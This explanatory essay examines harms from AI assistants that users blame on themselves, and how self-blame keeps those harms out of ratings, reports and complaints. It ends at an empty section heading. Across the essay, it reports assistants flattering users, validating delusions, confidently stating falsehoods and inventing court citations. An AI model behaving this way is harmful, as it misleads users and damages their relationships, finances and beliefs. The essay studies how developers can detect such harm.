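# Harms from AI assistants that users blame on themselves, and how to detect them

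## How a user's harm reaches a developer, and where self-blame stops it

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and writes text on request. People ask assistants about money, health, work and family, and some are harmed as a result. Harm here means a setback to a person's health, money, relationships, work, skills or beliefs that would have been absent or smaller had the assistant behaved differently. Some harmed users blame themselves, meaning they believe their own failing caused the harm, whether or not they are partly right. These users have little reason to complain, so a developer that waits for complaints may never learn about them.

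In an invented case, a woman quarrels with her sister, asks an assistant to write a message that will settle it, and sends the text unchanged. Her sister stops answering. The next day the woman rereads the message, finds it cold and unlike her, and thinks, "I should have known better." *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Claude, describes about 50 real cases in which people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the assistant had drafted or coached, and then regretted it. Some blamed themselves ("I should have listened to my own intuition"), and some blamed the assistant ("you made me do stupid things"). The researchers could find these people only because they expressed their regret in the same conversation, whereas the woman in the invented case never returned to hers.

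### The channels, and who sees them

The most accessible channel is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. They are a form of explicit feedback, which is anything users deliberately send about an answer or a product. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 8 had no feedback tool. When the buttons led to a multiple-choice form, it always listed complaints about quality, such as relevance or accuracy, but only sometimes listed harm, bias or offensive content. The researchers also gave 13 eBay users imagined problems to report. Some of those with a serious problem skipped the buttons and looked for another way to report it, because they saw the buttons as a way to vote.

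Most of the products gave users no indication of who would read their feedback. Anthropic tells consumers somewhat more. Clicking a thumb stores the whole conversation for up to five years, and the company removes the link to the user's identity before using the material. *Is my data used for model training?*, an Anthropic page for business customers, adds that the company does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations, and that an organisation can switch the thumbs off. These rules protect privacy, but they also mean that an analyst who finds a thumbs-up on the message to the sister cannot identify the user to follow up a week later. Under the business terms, if the woman mentions the silence in a new conversation, nobody will connect it to the rating.

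Report forms go to the developer's reviewers, and most of the wording on them is about content that breaks a rule. OpenAI's *Report Content* form is for "potential policy violations or illegal content", and reports stay confidential between the reporter and the company. Inside ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's help pages, the user taps thumbs down, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". A cold message to a sister breaks no policy or law, so there is no obvious option for reporting it. Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* is broader and covers anything the user considers harmful. The woman could report the message under that wording, but only if she thought the message was harmful rather than blaming her own carelessness in sending it.

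Users can also complain to the company's support staff or to a regulator. Gizmodo's *This Was Trauma by Simulation* draws on complaints about ChatGPT that Americans sent to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. Reporters obtained them through a public-records request, without which the complaints would have stayed with the agency.

Developers can read public posts and have acted on them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes how an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter its users, many of whom complained online, and how the company withdrew the update about a week later. The paper adds that public posts favour problems that spread well. The flattery affected nearly every user and made for funny screenshots. The message to the sister would make a poor post, and the person who would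 have to write it is embarrassed by what happened.

The last route is through public incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, which both draw on news reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, judge that these databases capture a fraction of all harms and include too many sudden, dramatic events and too few chronic or diffuse ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, has the same limitation. A dependency that builds up slowly rarely produces an event that anyone could report, and every account in the collection came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform. Legal duties to report add little here. California's covers only the largest developers and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control,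 while the EU's definition of a "serious incident", as Mengesha and colleagues point out, leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

### The reporting chain

Thumbs, forms, complaints and posts are all voluntary reporting, so the developer learns of a harm only when someone chooses to report it. Dai and colleagues propose a more systematic version, in which an organisation collects and aggregates reports about one AI system. People would send a report "when they believe they have experienced harm due to the system", which assumes that they have noticed a harm and traced it to the system.

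The sociologists of law Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) called these steps naming, blaming and claiming in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*. Their example is a shipyard worker with asbestosis. For years, such workers took it for granted that installing insulation would leave them short of breath. Naming happens when the worker sees his breathlessness as an injury, blaming when he holds his employer or the manufacturer responsible, and claiming when he asks them for a remedy. Most cases drop out early, before any institution could count them. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat argued that people who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as an injury, and less likely to voice a grievance even when they do.

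For a developer the chain needs one more link, because someone at the company has to recognise a report for what it is. The expected number of reports is then:

expected reports = people harmed × share who notice × share who attribute it to the assistant × share who then report × share of reports recognised

Each share is a fraction of the people who remain after the previous step. The numbers below are invented to show how the shares multiply. The right-hand columns change only the share of people who trace the harm to the assistant.

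| Step | Share | People left | Share, with more attribution | People left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed | – | 10,000 | – | 10,000 |
| Notice the harm | 60% | 6,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
| Attribute it to the assistant | 5% | 300 | 60% | 3,600 |
| Report it | 5% | 15 | 5% | 180 |
| Developer recognises the report | 50% | 7.5 | 50% | 90 |

The detection rate, the share of real harms that a method finds, is 0.075% in the first case and 0.9% in the second. The assistant did the same damage in both cases, but the developer received twelve times as many reports in the second.

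A developer also cannot work out from the number of reports how many people were harmed. Seven or eight reports could come from 10,000 harmed people if 5% attribute the harm to the assistant, or from 833 if 60% do. Mengesha and colleagues make a related complaint that incident counts mix together how readily people report, how widely they use a system, and how often each use does harm.

Report counts can also mislead a team comparing two harms. Suppose an assistant deletes files belonging to 1,000 people and damages the relationships of 10,000. Of those who notice the harm, 60% blame the assistant for the deleted files, but only 5% blame it for the damaged relationships. With the other shares as in the table, the developer would receive 9 reports about files and 7.5 about relationships. A team that prioritizes by number of reports would start with the deleted files, even though they affected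 a tenth as many people.

Complaints can also rise because people change whom they blame, even when the amount of harm stays the same. Felstiner and colleagues describe a Chicago television programme on which a woman told how police had strip-searched her over a routine traffic citation, and how she had sued and won. Hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories. Their searches had already happened, but they now felt outrage instead of shame. A developer could see a similar jump in complaints after a newspaper story about bad advice from chatbots, and could easily mistake it for a sign of a fault in the latest model.

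### Three kinds of missing harm

In the first version of the invented example, 10,000 people come to harm and the developer recognises 7.5 reports. Nearly all the other cases are lost in one of three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

Four thousand people never notice the harm. Someone who has taken on a false belief from an assistant does not experience it as false, and someone whose writing has slowly got worse may have nothing to compare it with. Asking these people about harm will not help, so somebody else has to look for it, by checking the assistant's advice against the facts or by comparing users' outcomes with those of similar people who don't use it. Felstiner and colleagues give the example of house buyers with unfair loans, whom a researcher could identify by reading the loan documents. They also warn that questioning people about symptoms may change what those people perceive,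 which makes unnoticed harm hard to count by interview.

Another 5,700 notice the harm but do not trace it to the assistant. A few will blame bad luck or another person, but this group also includes the users who blame themselves, such as the woman with the sister. Unlike the 4,000, she knows what happened. She can say yes if someone asks whether she has fallen out with anybody in the past month after sending a message that an assistant helped to write, but if asked whether the assistant has harmed her, she will probably say no and believe it. The remedy is to ask users what happened and have someone else determine the cause.

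That leaves 285 who do blame the assistant and tell the developer nothing. Some have decided that the assistant's benefits outweigh its errors. In interviews for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), a small-business owner described a chatbot-built presentation that had nearly embarrassed her in front of investors. She kept using chatbots because she felt that they had brought her much closer to her potential. A person who accepts an error as part of using a good tool has little reason to report it. Others don't bother. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4% contained any feedback, and much of that was as uninformative as "wrong". (That figure covers all conversations, good and bad, so it cannot replace the invented 5%.) Ordinary improvements, such as a visible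 button, a category that fits and a reply, are right for this group.

The reply matters because reports that reach the company can still lead to nothing, as half of the 15 do in the example. For *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, a September 2025 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, researchers used the account of a supposed 13-year-old to report 20 harmful ChatGPT answers and received one response in two weeks. OpenAI may have acted on some of the other reports without writing back. Its stated procedure is stronger evidence. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, reviewers who find no breach of the law or of the company's terms close the report without further action. This is a sensible way to moderate content, but it would also close a report that read "I followed the advice and it went badly".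 Some companies do worse than close the report. A few users of companion chatbots interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) had tried to report harm and met deflection, blame or silence. If a company tells users that the harm was their fault, they may well come to believe it.

Developers tend to improve the report button first, because doing so is easy and within their control. But even if all 300 people who blame the assistant reported the harm, and the developer recognised every report, the count would rise from 7.5 to 300 and still miss 97% of the harm. Felstiner and colleagues similarly suspected that reforms making courts cheaper and simpler would mostly help people who had already recognised a wrong and found someone to hold responsible.

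### When the user is partly right

These users often were careless. Suppose the woman told the assistant only that her sister was being unreasonable, and left out that the sister had just lost her job. She was angry and did not reread the draft. But the assistant wrote a harsh message and assured her that the tone was right.

Whether the assistant caused harm depends on what would have happened had it behaved differently. If it had asked one question about the sister's situation, the woman might have mentioned the job, received a gentler draft, and still be on speaking terms with her sister. In that case the assistant's behaviour was a cause. Rereading the draft might also have stopped her from sending it, in which case her haste was a cause too. But her haste does not reduce the assistant's responsibility, even if she is right to blame herself.

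The test needs to compare the assistant's response with a sensible alternative that the developer could build, such as a clarifying question or a warning that the draft sounded harsh. A developer would learn very little from comparing it with a refusal to write any messages, because that would have changed a great many quarrels.

Users can also blame the assistant by mistake. Perhaps the sister had decided to break off contact a week earlier and no message would have changed her mind. If the woman then reports that the assistant ruined the relationship, her report is sincere but wrong. The formula leaves out such reports because it starts from people who really came to harm, but developers do receive them. A developer that encouraged users to blame the assistant more often would therefore collect more mistaken reports as well as more true ones.

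Attribution is what the user believes caused the harm, while causation depends on how what happened compares with what would have happened otherwise. The woman can reliably report that her sister stopped answering, but she can't observe how her sister would have responded to a different draft.

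## Choosing which harms to look for: when users blame themselves

A developer cannot search for every harm at once, and self-blame hides some harms much better than others. The harms people blame on themselves need a separate search, but there may not be many of them. Psychologists have long described a self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for successes and blame failures on other people or things. If users of assistants show it too, most people who notice a harm will blame the assistant, and complaints will reveal far more than they would if only 5% blamed it.

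### When people blame the computer

Moon and Nass (1998), in *Are Computers Scapegoats*, looked for this bias in 80 people working with computers. They varied whether the computer's "personality" resembled the participant's, how much control the participant had, and whether the outcome was good or bad. After a bad outcome, people with a similar computer blamed it less, and themselves more, than people with a dissimilar one. After a good outcome, they gave it more of the credit. Participants with more control attributed the outcome more to themselves, whether it was good or bad. *Don't Blame the Computer* (2003), a later article by Moon, found that the bias was weaker among people who had first told the computer personal things about themselves.

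People tell assistants about their marriages and their health, the assistant answers in a similar tone, and users steer it with every prompt. If the old results carry over, these are the conditions under which people blame a computer least. But the results compare groups, so "more likely to blame themselves" could still mean that only a minority did, and a laboratory task doesn't put anyone's relationship with a sister at risk.

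Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, Jia, Wu and Sundar (2022) sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a navigation app, then randomly told each of them that they had come first or 68th out of 74. Winning or losing made no statistically significant difference to how much students attributed the result to the app or to themselves, although the difference for themselves came close (p = 0.06). Less sociable students attributed more of the result to themselves after a win than after a loss, while more sociable students showed little of this or even the reverse. With only 31 participants, the study could have missed a real effect. It also measured attribution by asking whether students had felt in control and whether the app had acted deliberately, which is different from asking whose fault the result was.

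How much of the work the user does seems to matter more reliably. *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users* (2004) found that the bias grew with the software agent's autonomy, which fits Moon and Nass's result about control. In an experiment on airlines and banks, *Online service failure, consumer attributions and expectations* found that online customers blamed themselves more for service failures than offline customers did. Online customers fill in the form themselves, with no clerk involved. This evidence suggests that an assistant will probably draw fewer complaints if it gives the user a wrong date to type into the airline's website than if it books the flight for the wrong day itself.

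Interviews with chatbot users also give direct evidence that some blame the chatbot. For *Memory Limitations and Relationship Maintenance in Human-AI Chatbot Interactions*, Danisan (2026) interviewed 12 users of ChatGPT and Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, about times when the chatbot forgot something they had told it. Ten said they were annoyed and frustrated. One had explained which car was theirs in a small crash, but ChatGPT kept writing their letter from the other driver's side. Users repeated details and started new chats to fix the problems, but they were mostly annoyed at the chatbot.

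Danisan recruited people who remembered such a failure, which favours failures that are easy to spot. These users also already knew the right answer. One, whose chatbot had forgotten what they looked like, said, "I know that's wrong... because it's me." Users probably blame an assistant most readily when they can check its answer against something they know for certain. They can't do that with advice about a sister, or with a skill that fades over a year.

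### People speaking about their own case

*I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 30 African American users of voice technology kept a diary of its failures for two weeks. Earlier research had found that commercial speech recognition made up to twice as many word errors for African American speakers as for white speakers. The researchers picked people who already believed that errors happened because of the way they spoke. Most still blamed the technology. Nine said that its makers hadn't designed it for accents and slang, and six said that it didn't understand their speech patterns. Five attributed the errors to how they had spoken, for example too fast.

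The share of users in general who blame themselves could be higher or lower than five in 30, because of how the study selected its participants. Everyone in the study connected the errors with their own speech, which may have raised the number who blamed themselves. But some participants already had an explanation that blamed the maker, which may have lowered it. One man in Chicago described the technology as "made for the standard middle-aged white American". The woman whose sister stopped answering has no such explanation for why the assistant failed her.

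The diary study also found that 28 of the 30 participants changed how they spoke to get results. Far more people adapted to the fault than blamed themselves for it. A developer could miss both groups, because a command that works after the speaker drops their dialect looks like a success in the system's logs.

Delusional conversations are long exchanges in which a chatbot feeds a user's false and often grandiose beliefs. For *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people from an online community for people who had had such conversations. The Stanford-led team's poster quotes "Stupid" and "I was just wrong". These sound like self-reproach, but the poster gives them without context, so we can't tell how many of the nine felt this way or whether the same people also blamed the company. Recruiting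 from this community probably also understates self-blame, because its members have already connected what happened to them with a chatbot, and people who think they were simply foolish have less reason to join.

One fuller account shows that blame can be mixed. *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026) tells the story of Micky Small, a Californian screenwriter. In spring 2025, ChatGPT told her that she would meet her soulmate at a beach on 27 April. She went, but nobody came. ChatGPT then told her the meeting would be at a Los Angeles bookstore on 24 May at 3:14 p.m., and she went there too. Small blamed the chatbot and told it so ("You did it more than once!"). She also stresses that she never asked it for role play, because the first thing people say is "you just prompted it". Yet looking back she says "I was engaging with myself", and she now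 sets her own guardrails when she uses chatbots.

In Sharma and colleagues' study, the people who regretted messages that Claude had drafted were similarly split, with some blaming their own judgment and others blaming the assistant. These findings support the claim that a substantial minority of users blame themselves at least in part, but not that users generally do.

### What onlookers say about other users

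Onlookers often blame users more than users blame themselves. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, showed 28 people seven invented ChatGPT conversations in which the AI behaved badly, for instance by insulting someone who had asked for a confidence boost. For every conversation, some participants blamed the user, most often for not understanding the AI's limits or for not ending the conversation. Those who knew the technology better often blamed the prompt, and one said, "I think the person did not give clear parameters." Participants blamed the user least when the chatbot was visibly broken, as when it told someone writing a paper to embrace chaos because "logical consistency is a prison".

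*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, offers similar evidence. Earlier research on manipulative websites had found that people overwhelmingly blamed the company. With chatbots, people variously blamed the company, the model and the user. One participant held users responsible because "they just blindly trust" the model. However, the participant referred to users as "they", which falls well short of admitting a mistake of their own.

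In the three studies reported in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), 1,153 participants blamed both developers and users heavily for harm by AI. The studies covered AI that makes consequential decisions, such as who gets a job or bail, so the "user" is typically an employer or a court that relies on the system, and the person harmed is someone else. The results therefore don't show whether the person harmed, such as an applicant rejected by a discriminatory hiring tool, blames herself.

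Onlookers' opinions of harmed users can't show how often those users blame themselves, but they can affect reporting. Small had learned to expect people to accuse her of prompting the chatbot's story, and someone who expects that accusation may decide not to report what happened. The developer's reviewers are also onlookers, and they know the technology better than most. If they think as Banks's more experienced participants did, they will classify a true report of harm as poor prompting.

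### What pushes blame towards the user

When an assistant gives advice, the user nearly always takes the final step, as the woman did when she sent the cold message the assistant had written. Moon and Nass's finding about control suggests that taking this step is enough to make people accept more of the blame. The step is part of how the product works, and no change of wording will remove it.

The wording of an assistant's notices may also affect whom users blame. ChatGPT's chat page, like those of other assistants, carries a notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The notice is true and useful beforehand, but a user who is harmed after not checking has also broken a stated rule. Whether this changes whom people blame is an open question, since none of the experiments described above varied such a notice. The nearest evidence comes from one of Banks's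 conversations, in which a chatbot reveals that it has been using a person's chats to improve itself and make money. Five participants, who were onlookers, thought the person should have known this from general knowledge, rather than from a notice on a screen.

In a related study, Lima and colleagues found that simple explanations of an AI system's decision made no difference to how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users. They also cite an older experiment in which people did blame users less when the machine explained its mistake. A developer could cheaply test the effect of a notice by showing it to a random half of a group of volunteers, giving everyone the same wrong answer in a task with a small cash prize, and then asking them who was at fault and whether they would report the error.

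What an assistant says after a mistake could also affect whom users blame. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers seek to reduce harm to multicultural users of voice assistants* reports that researchers Wenzel and Kaufman asked users what a device might say after mishearing them. One suggestion was "blame redirection", an explanation of the error that doesn't blame the user. If that works, a reply such as "try rephrasing your question" presumably makes users more likely to blame themselves.

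Advice on prompting has a similar side effect. Better prompts do get better answers, but after any failure users can think of a better prompt, so they can always blame the way they asked. The woman, for example, could have mentioned that her sister had lost her job. Yang and colleagues suggest a simple message about how AI works as one possible safeguard against delusional conversations. The message might well prevent some of them, but it would also give people who are still taken in another reason to blame themselves, because they had been told how AI works.

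At work, users often have a duty to check an assistant's output, as the two lawyers did in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). A federal judge in New York fined them and their firm $5,000 after they relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. An employee who knows about such cases and finds an invented figure in a report already sent to a client has good reason to correct it quietly and tell nobody, especially not the software company.

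Shame can also keep users from complaining. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Several had turned to a chatbot because they didn't want to burden friends or look as if they were struggling. One said, "I feel no shame or judgment when I am using this chatbot." If the chatbot makes things worse, complaining means telling a stranger about the problem they were hiding and where they went for help. Therapy clients who get worse can be in much the same position.

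### Does the moral crumple zone fit?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a related pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argued that when an automated system fails, the blame often falls on a human who had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest human operator. In one of her cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, much of the blame went to the operators, although a light on their control panel had led them to think that a stuck-open valve was closed.

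The comparison only partly fits consumer assistants. The outcome is the same, because a user who takes the blame shields the developer from a complaint. But the woman had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, who had to act on what the panel showed them in an emergency. She could have waited a day or thrown the draft away, so some of the blame she accepts is fair.

She had less control over other things. She couldn't know that the assistant would praise the tone of a harsh message, and someone who learns a false fact from an assistant gets no warning that it is false. Elish's cases also differ in that investigators and the press assigned the blame. A consumer who blames herself does it privately, so there is no inquiry in which anyone could challenge her conclusion. That makes the harm harder to detect than in the operators' case, which left a public record.

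The idea applies best to the workplace. An employee is in nearly the position Elish described when her firm tells her to use an assistant, doubles her workload because of it, and holds her responsible for every error. She doesn't have time to check everything she signs.

### Scoring five harms

A developer can choose which harms to look for by scoring each one from 1 to 3 on three questions. A higher score means that voluntary reporting will work less well.

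- Noticing: do most affected people notice the harm (1), some (2) or few (3)?
- Self-blame: of those who notice, do few blame themselves (1), a good share at least partly (2) or most (3)?
- Delay: does the harm come to light within a day (1), within a month (2) or later (3)?

In the table, E marks a score that rests on evidence and J one that rests on judgement.

| Harm | Noticing | Self-blame | Delay |
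|---|---|---|---|
| Bad relationship advice acted on | 1 (J) | 2 (E) | 2 (J) |
| Lost skills | 3 (J) | 2 (J) | 3 (J) |
| Unchecked errors at work | 2 (J) | 3 (J) | 2 (J) |
| Dependence | 3 (E) | 2 (J) | 3 (J) |
| False beliefs | 3 (E) | 2 (E) | 3 (E) |

Only five of the fifteen scores rest on evidence, and the evidence is thin. The self-blame score for relationship advice comes from the regretful messages in Claude conversations. The noticing score for dependence comes from a study by Vecchione and colleagues. Its participants mostly started with practical tasks and gradually came to rely on the chatbot for support. One said, "I don't think I actually realized it was happening." Many also knew the risks and carried on, which makes it easy to see the result as their own choice, but the study didn't measure whom they blamed.

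The scores for false beliefs rely on the Stanford interviews and on Small, who spent about two months believing what ChatGPT told her. Those are extreme cases. Someone with a wrong idea about pension rules may hold it for decades and never feel stupid, because nothing corrects it.

Lost skills score below 3 for self-blame because some of the people Banks interviewed listed making people lazy among the bad things that AI does, so at least some users would blame the technology. Still, a person who can no longer write a difficult letter may well conclude that they have become lazy. Unchecked errors at work get the only 3, because the user had a duty to check the work and signed it. This is the least certain score in the table, since office workers have always complained freely about bad software and may do the same with AI assistants.

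The total of each harm's scores is a poor guide to where to start, because the columns call for different methods. Relationship advice has the lowest total, 5, compared with 7 for work errors and 8 for each of the other three. But asking users what happened works only for harms they notice, so relationship advice and work errors are the first two to ask about. The delay column suggests asking about a month after the conversation. Detecting lost skills requires a test instead.

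The scores also leave out how many people a harm affects and how badly. A developer would need to estimate both before deciding how much to spend on each search.

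## Checking what ratings, complaints and public posts can detect

A developer can check whether its ratings detect a harm without asking any users. Someone who hasn't seen the ratings identifies a set of harmful conversations, and the developer then looks up how users rated them. If these conversations get thumbs-down more often than conversations in general, the ratings provide some information about the harm. If they get thumbs-down less often, a team that treats a rise in thumbs-up as good news may be mistaking an increase in harm for an improvement.

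### How to run the audit

1. Define one harm in writing and draw a random sample of conversations. Have reviewers, either people or an AI model, mark those that fit the definition, and hide the ratings from them.
2. Count how many of the marked conversations received any rating.
3. Work out what share of those ratings were thumbs-up.
4. Compare this with the baseline, which is the thumbs-up share among all rated conversations.
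5. Do the same for each other harm separately, because users may like one and hate another.

Conversations that are both harmful and rated are rare, so steps 3 and 4 will usually need an extra sample drawn only from rated conversations. The share of the harm that thumbs-down find is then:

detection rate = share of harmful conversations that users rate × share of those ratings that are thumbs-down

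The first factor is probably small. The earlier figure of under 4% is for feedback typed into the chat, but suppose users also click thumbs-up or thumbs-down in 4% of harmful conversations. Thumbs-down ratings would then identify at most 4% of those conversations, and only 0.8% if one click in five were a thumbs-down.

A low detection rate need not matter to a developer with millions of conversations, since a few hundred thumbs-down can reveal a pattern. What matters then is whether the harm is more common among the thumbs-down than among the thumbs-up. In this invented example, users like one harm and dislike the other:

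| Rated conversations | Number | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Per 1,000 thumbs-up | Per 1,000 thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30,000 | – | – |
| User came away with a false belief | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 11.4 | 6.7 |
| User regretted acting on advice | 100 | 30 | 70 | 0.4 | 2.3 |

A team short of time might review only thumbs-down conversations. This would work well for finding regretted advice, which is more than five times as common there. For finding false beliefs, it would be worse than choosing rated conversations at random, and reviewers would do better to read the conversations users liked.

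### Which harmful conversations users like

Sharma and colleagues, who found the regretted messages described earlier, ran something very close to this audit on Claude. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They were looking for "disempowerment", which they divide into three kinds:

- In reality distortion, the user comes to believe something false, for example that relatives and the police are stalking them together.
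- In value judgement distortion, the user takes over the assistant's moral verdict in place of their own, for example that a partner is "toxic".
- In action distortion, the user does something that doesn't fit their values, such as sending a message the assistant wrote.

The researchers could rarely see what a user really valued or did afterwards, so they mostly measured potential, meaning whether the conversation could have had one of these effects. Similarly, a doctor could mislead a patient who relies on their judgement, but usually doesn't. The researchers called disempowerment actualised only when the conversation contained a sign of it, such as an expression of regret ("I can't believe I listened to what you said") or an action based on a false belief.

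They first applied this scheme to 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest from none to severe. On a test set that people also graded, more than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of the human grades. This is a loose standard because the scale has only four levels, and a one-level error can turn "mild" into "moderate", which counts as a finding.

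Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of conversations about software. The model detected actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and actualised action distortion in 0.018% (about 270). It detected no actualised value judgement distortion. The researchers consider these rates a lower bound.

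For the ratings they needed older data. Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a limited time but keeps rated ones for longer, so they sampled more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. They then compared the thumbs-up share for each kind with the baseline:

| Kind of distortion | Potential only needed | Actualised |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | above baseline | above baseline |
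| Value judgement | above baseline | well below baseline |
| Action | above baseline | well below baseline |

If users had noticed and disliked these risks, the ratings in the left-hand column should have been lower, and the pattern was the same across all subjects. This doesn't show that users enjoy being harmed. Most of these conversations may have done no damage, and an assistant that writes the whole message or gives a firm verdict is convenient. The researchers also couldn't know how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

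The top-right cell is the most worrying. These users had adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. Some lost money or faced legal trouble, but most went on believing. They are like the 4,000 people in the earlier example who never notice the harm, and their ratings made the product look better.

The two cells below it are the best evidence in favour of ratings. When users regretted an action or a judgement, they gave more thumbs-down ratings, so a developer that read those conversations would find some real harm. But somebody who has just told the assistant that its message was a mistake is already complaining, so it is unsurprising that they also click thumbs-down. We can learn little from this result about people who regret something and keep quiet.

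The comparison also can't show how people who blame themselves use the rating buttons. The AI-written summary of the regretted messages lists "crying and self-blame" among the consequences, but other users, as described earlier, blamed Claude. The comparison averages all of these users together, so the result could fall well below baseline even if only those who blamed Claude clicked thumbs-down. Anthropic could settle this by sorting the regretted conversations by whom the user blamed, then comparing how often each group rated at all and how often they clicked thumbs-down. This would be the most direct test so far of whether self-blame keeps harm out of the ratings.

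Users may also rate a response before its harm appears. The woman who quarrelled with her sister might well have clicked thumbs-up on the draft, because it said what she felt that evening. Unless she changes her rating after her sister stops answering, the developer counts the message as a success. The researchers' method also misses regret that she voices in a new conversation, because it examines each conversation separately.

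Trends in ratings are also hard to interpret. Among rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common during the year, rising sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't say why. The assistant may have done more damage, or users may have confided in it more. The assistant may also have made fewer simple mistakes, giving people less reason to rate ordinary conversations and making troubling ones a larger share of those rated.

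### Failures that draw no reaction

Users also complain in the chat itself, by correcting or scolding the assistant. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) measured how often they do so when something has gone wrong. The sample was 100,000 English conversations, excluding explicit and adversarial ones, from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats without their names.

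AI models labelled 62,557 conversations as containing a failure. In 12% of these the failure was visible, meaning the user reacted to it, and in 79% it was invisible, meaning the user gave no sign of a problem. The other 9% were mixed, meaning the user reacted to one failure but missed another. The most common invisible pattern was the "walkaway", in which the user stops writing with the problem unsolved. In a "silent mismatch" the assistant gives a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask, and in a "confidence trap" it states something false with certainty and the user accepts it.

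Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and see that it doesn't work. Silent mismatches were associated with creative writing, which is more like drafting a message to a sister than coding is.

The 79% figure covers failures rather than harms, so it can't be used as the share of harm that complaints miss. An off-target poem is a failure but harms nobody, and the cold message to the sister might count as a success because it did exactly what the woman asked. The study also examined complaints made in the chat, but not thumbs-down ratings or report forms.

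A user's silence also doesn't show whether they noticed a mistake. In 63% of the sampled conversations, the user sent only one message. Some of these users may have believed a wrong answer, while others may have spotted the mistake and gone to a search engine. The developer can't see the failure in either case, although the study defines invisible failures as ones the user didn't catch. Among conversations with more than one user message, the share of invisible failures falls to 50%, but this figure is also biased because it leaves out everyone who gave up after the first answer.

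AI models assigned the labels, and the evidence that the labels are right is weaker than it looks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the judgements about failure, but only after Potts and Sudhof gave both models the same short list of signals instead of the conversations. Several models had extracted these signals, such as "user corrects AI", beforehand. Two judges who read the same summary will tend to agree more. When the models read the full conversations, they agreed on 86% of the judgements about failure and only 49% of those about whether a conversation was a walkaway. None of these figures measures agreement with human readers.

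The 2023–24 models were also much weaker than later ones. To see whether the pattern persists, Potts and Sudhof had four newer models, including GPT-5.4, answer the prompts from 2,000 of the single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the great majority of failures were still invisible. The drop is informative, but the continued invisibility is close to automatic, because the original users never saw the new answers and so couldn't react to them.

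Both authors work at the company Bigspin AI and present their categories as a tool for monitoring AI products, so they have an interest in finding problems that ordinary monitoring misses. They have published their code and data, so anyone who doubts the labels can check them. Even if we discount their findings heavily, a developer that relies on users to object in the chat will miss a large share of its assistant's mistakes.

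A follow-up, *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), found that the assistant's failures were more likely to be invisible, and so to be missed, when users were less fluent. An AI model rated users' fluency, meaning how skilfully they worked with the assistant, in 26,958 conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. The main analysis left out two unusual batches, one of which involved a single image prompt that had gone viral. Conversations by the most fluent users contained a failure 64% of the time, against 24% for the least fluent, partly because fluent users attempted harder tasks. But only 22.1% of the failures in the most fluent users' conversations were invisible, against 85.6% for the least fluent.

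These rates imply that, in every 100 conversations, the most fluent users had about 14 invisible failures and 38 purely visible ones (59% of their failures). The least fluent users had about 21 invisible failures and 3 purely visible ones (12% of their failures). A developer counting complaints in the chat would conclude that its assistant served the most fluent users badly and the least fluent very well.

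Some of this gap comes from how fluency was defined. The model counted pushing back and refining as signs of fluency, and passive acceptance as a sign of low fluency, so fluent users were bound to react more. Potts and Sudhof still found the relationship after adjusting for the length and difficulty of the conversation, but that adjustment can't remove the overlap between being fluent and reacting. They also didn't measure blame. Beginners might stay silent because they think they asked badly, or because they don't realize anything is wrong.

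### The update that users liked in testing

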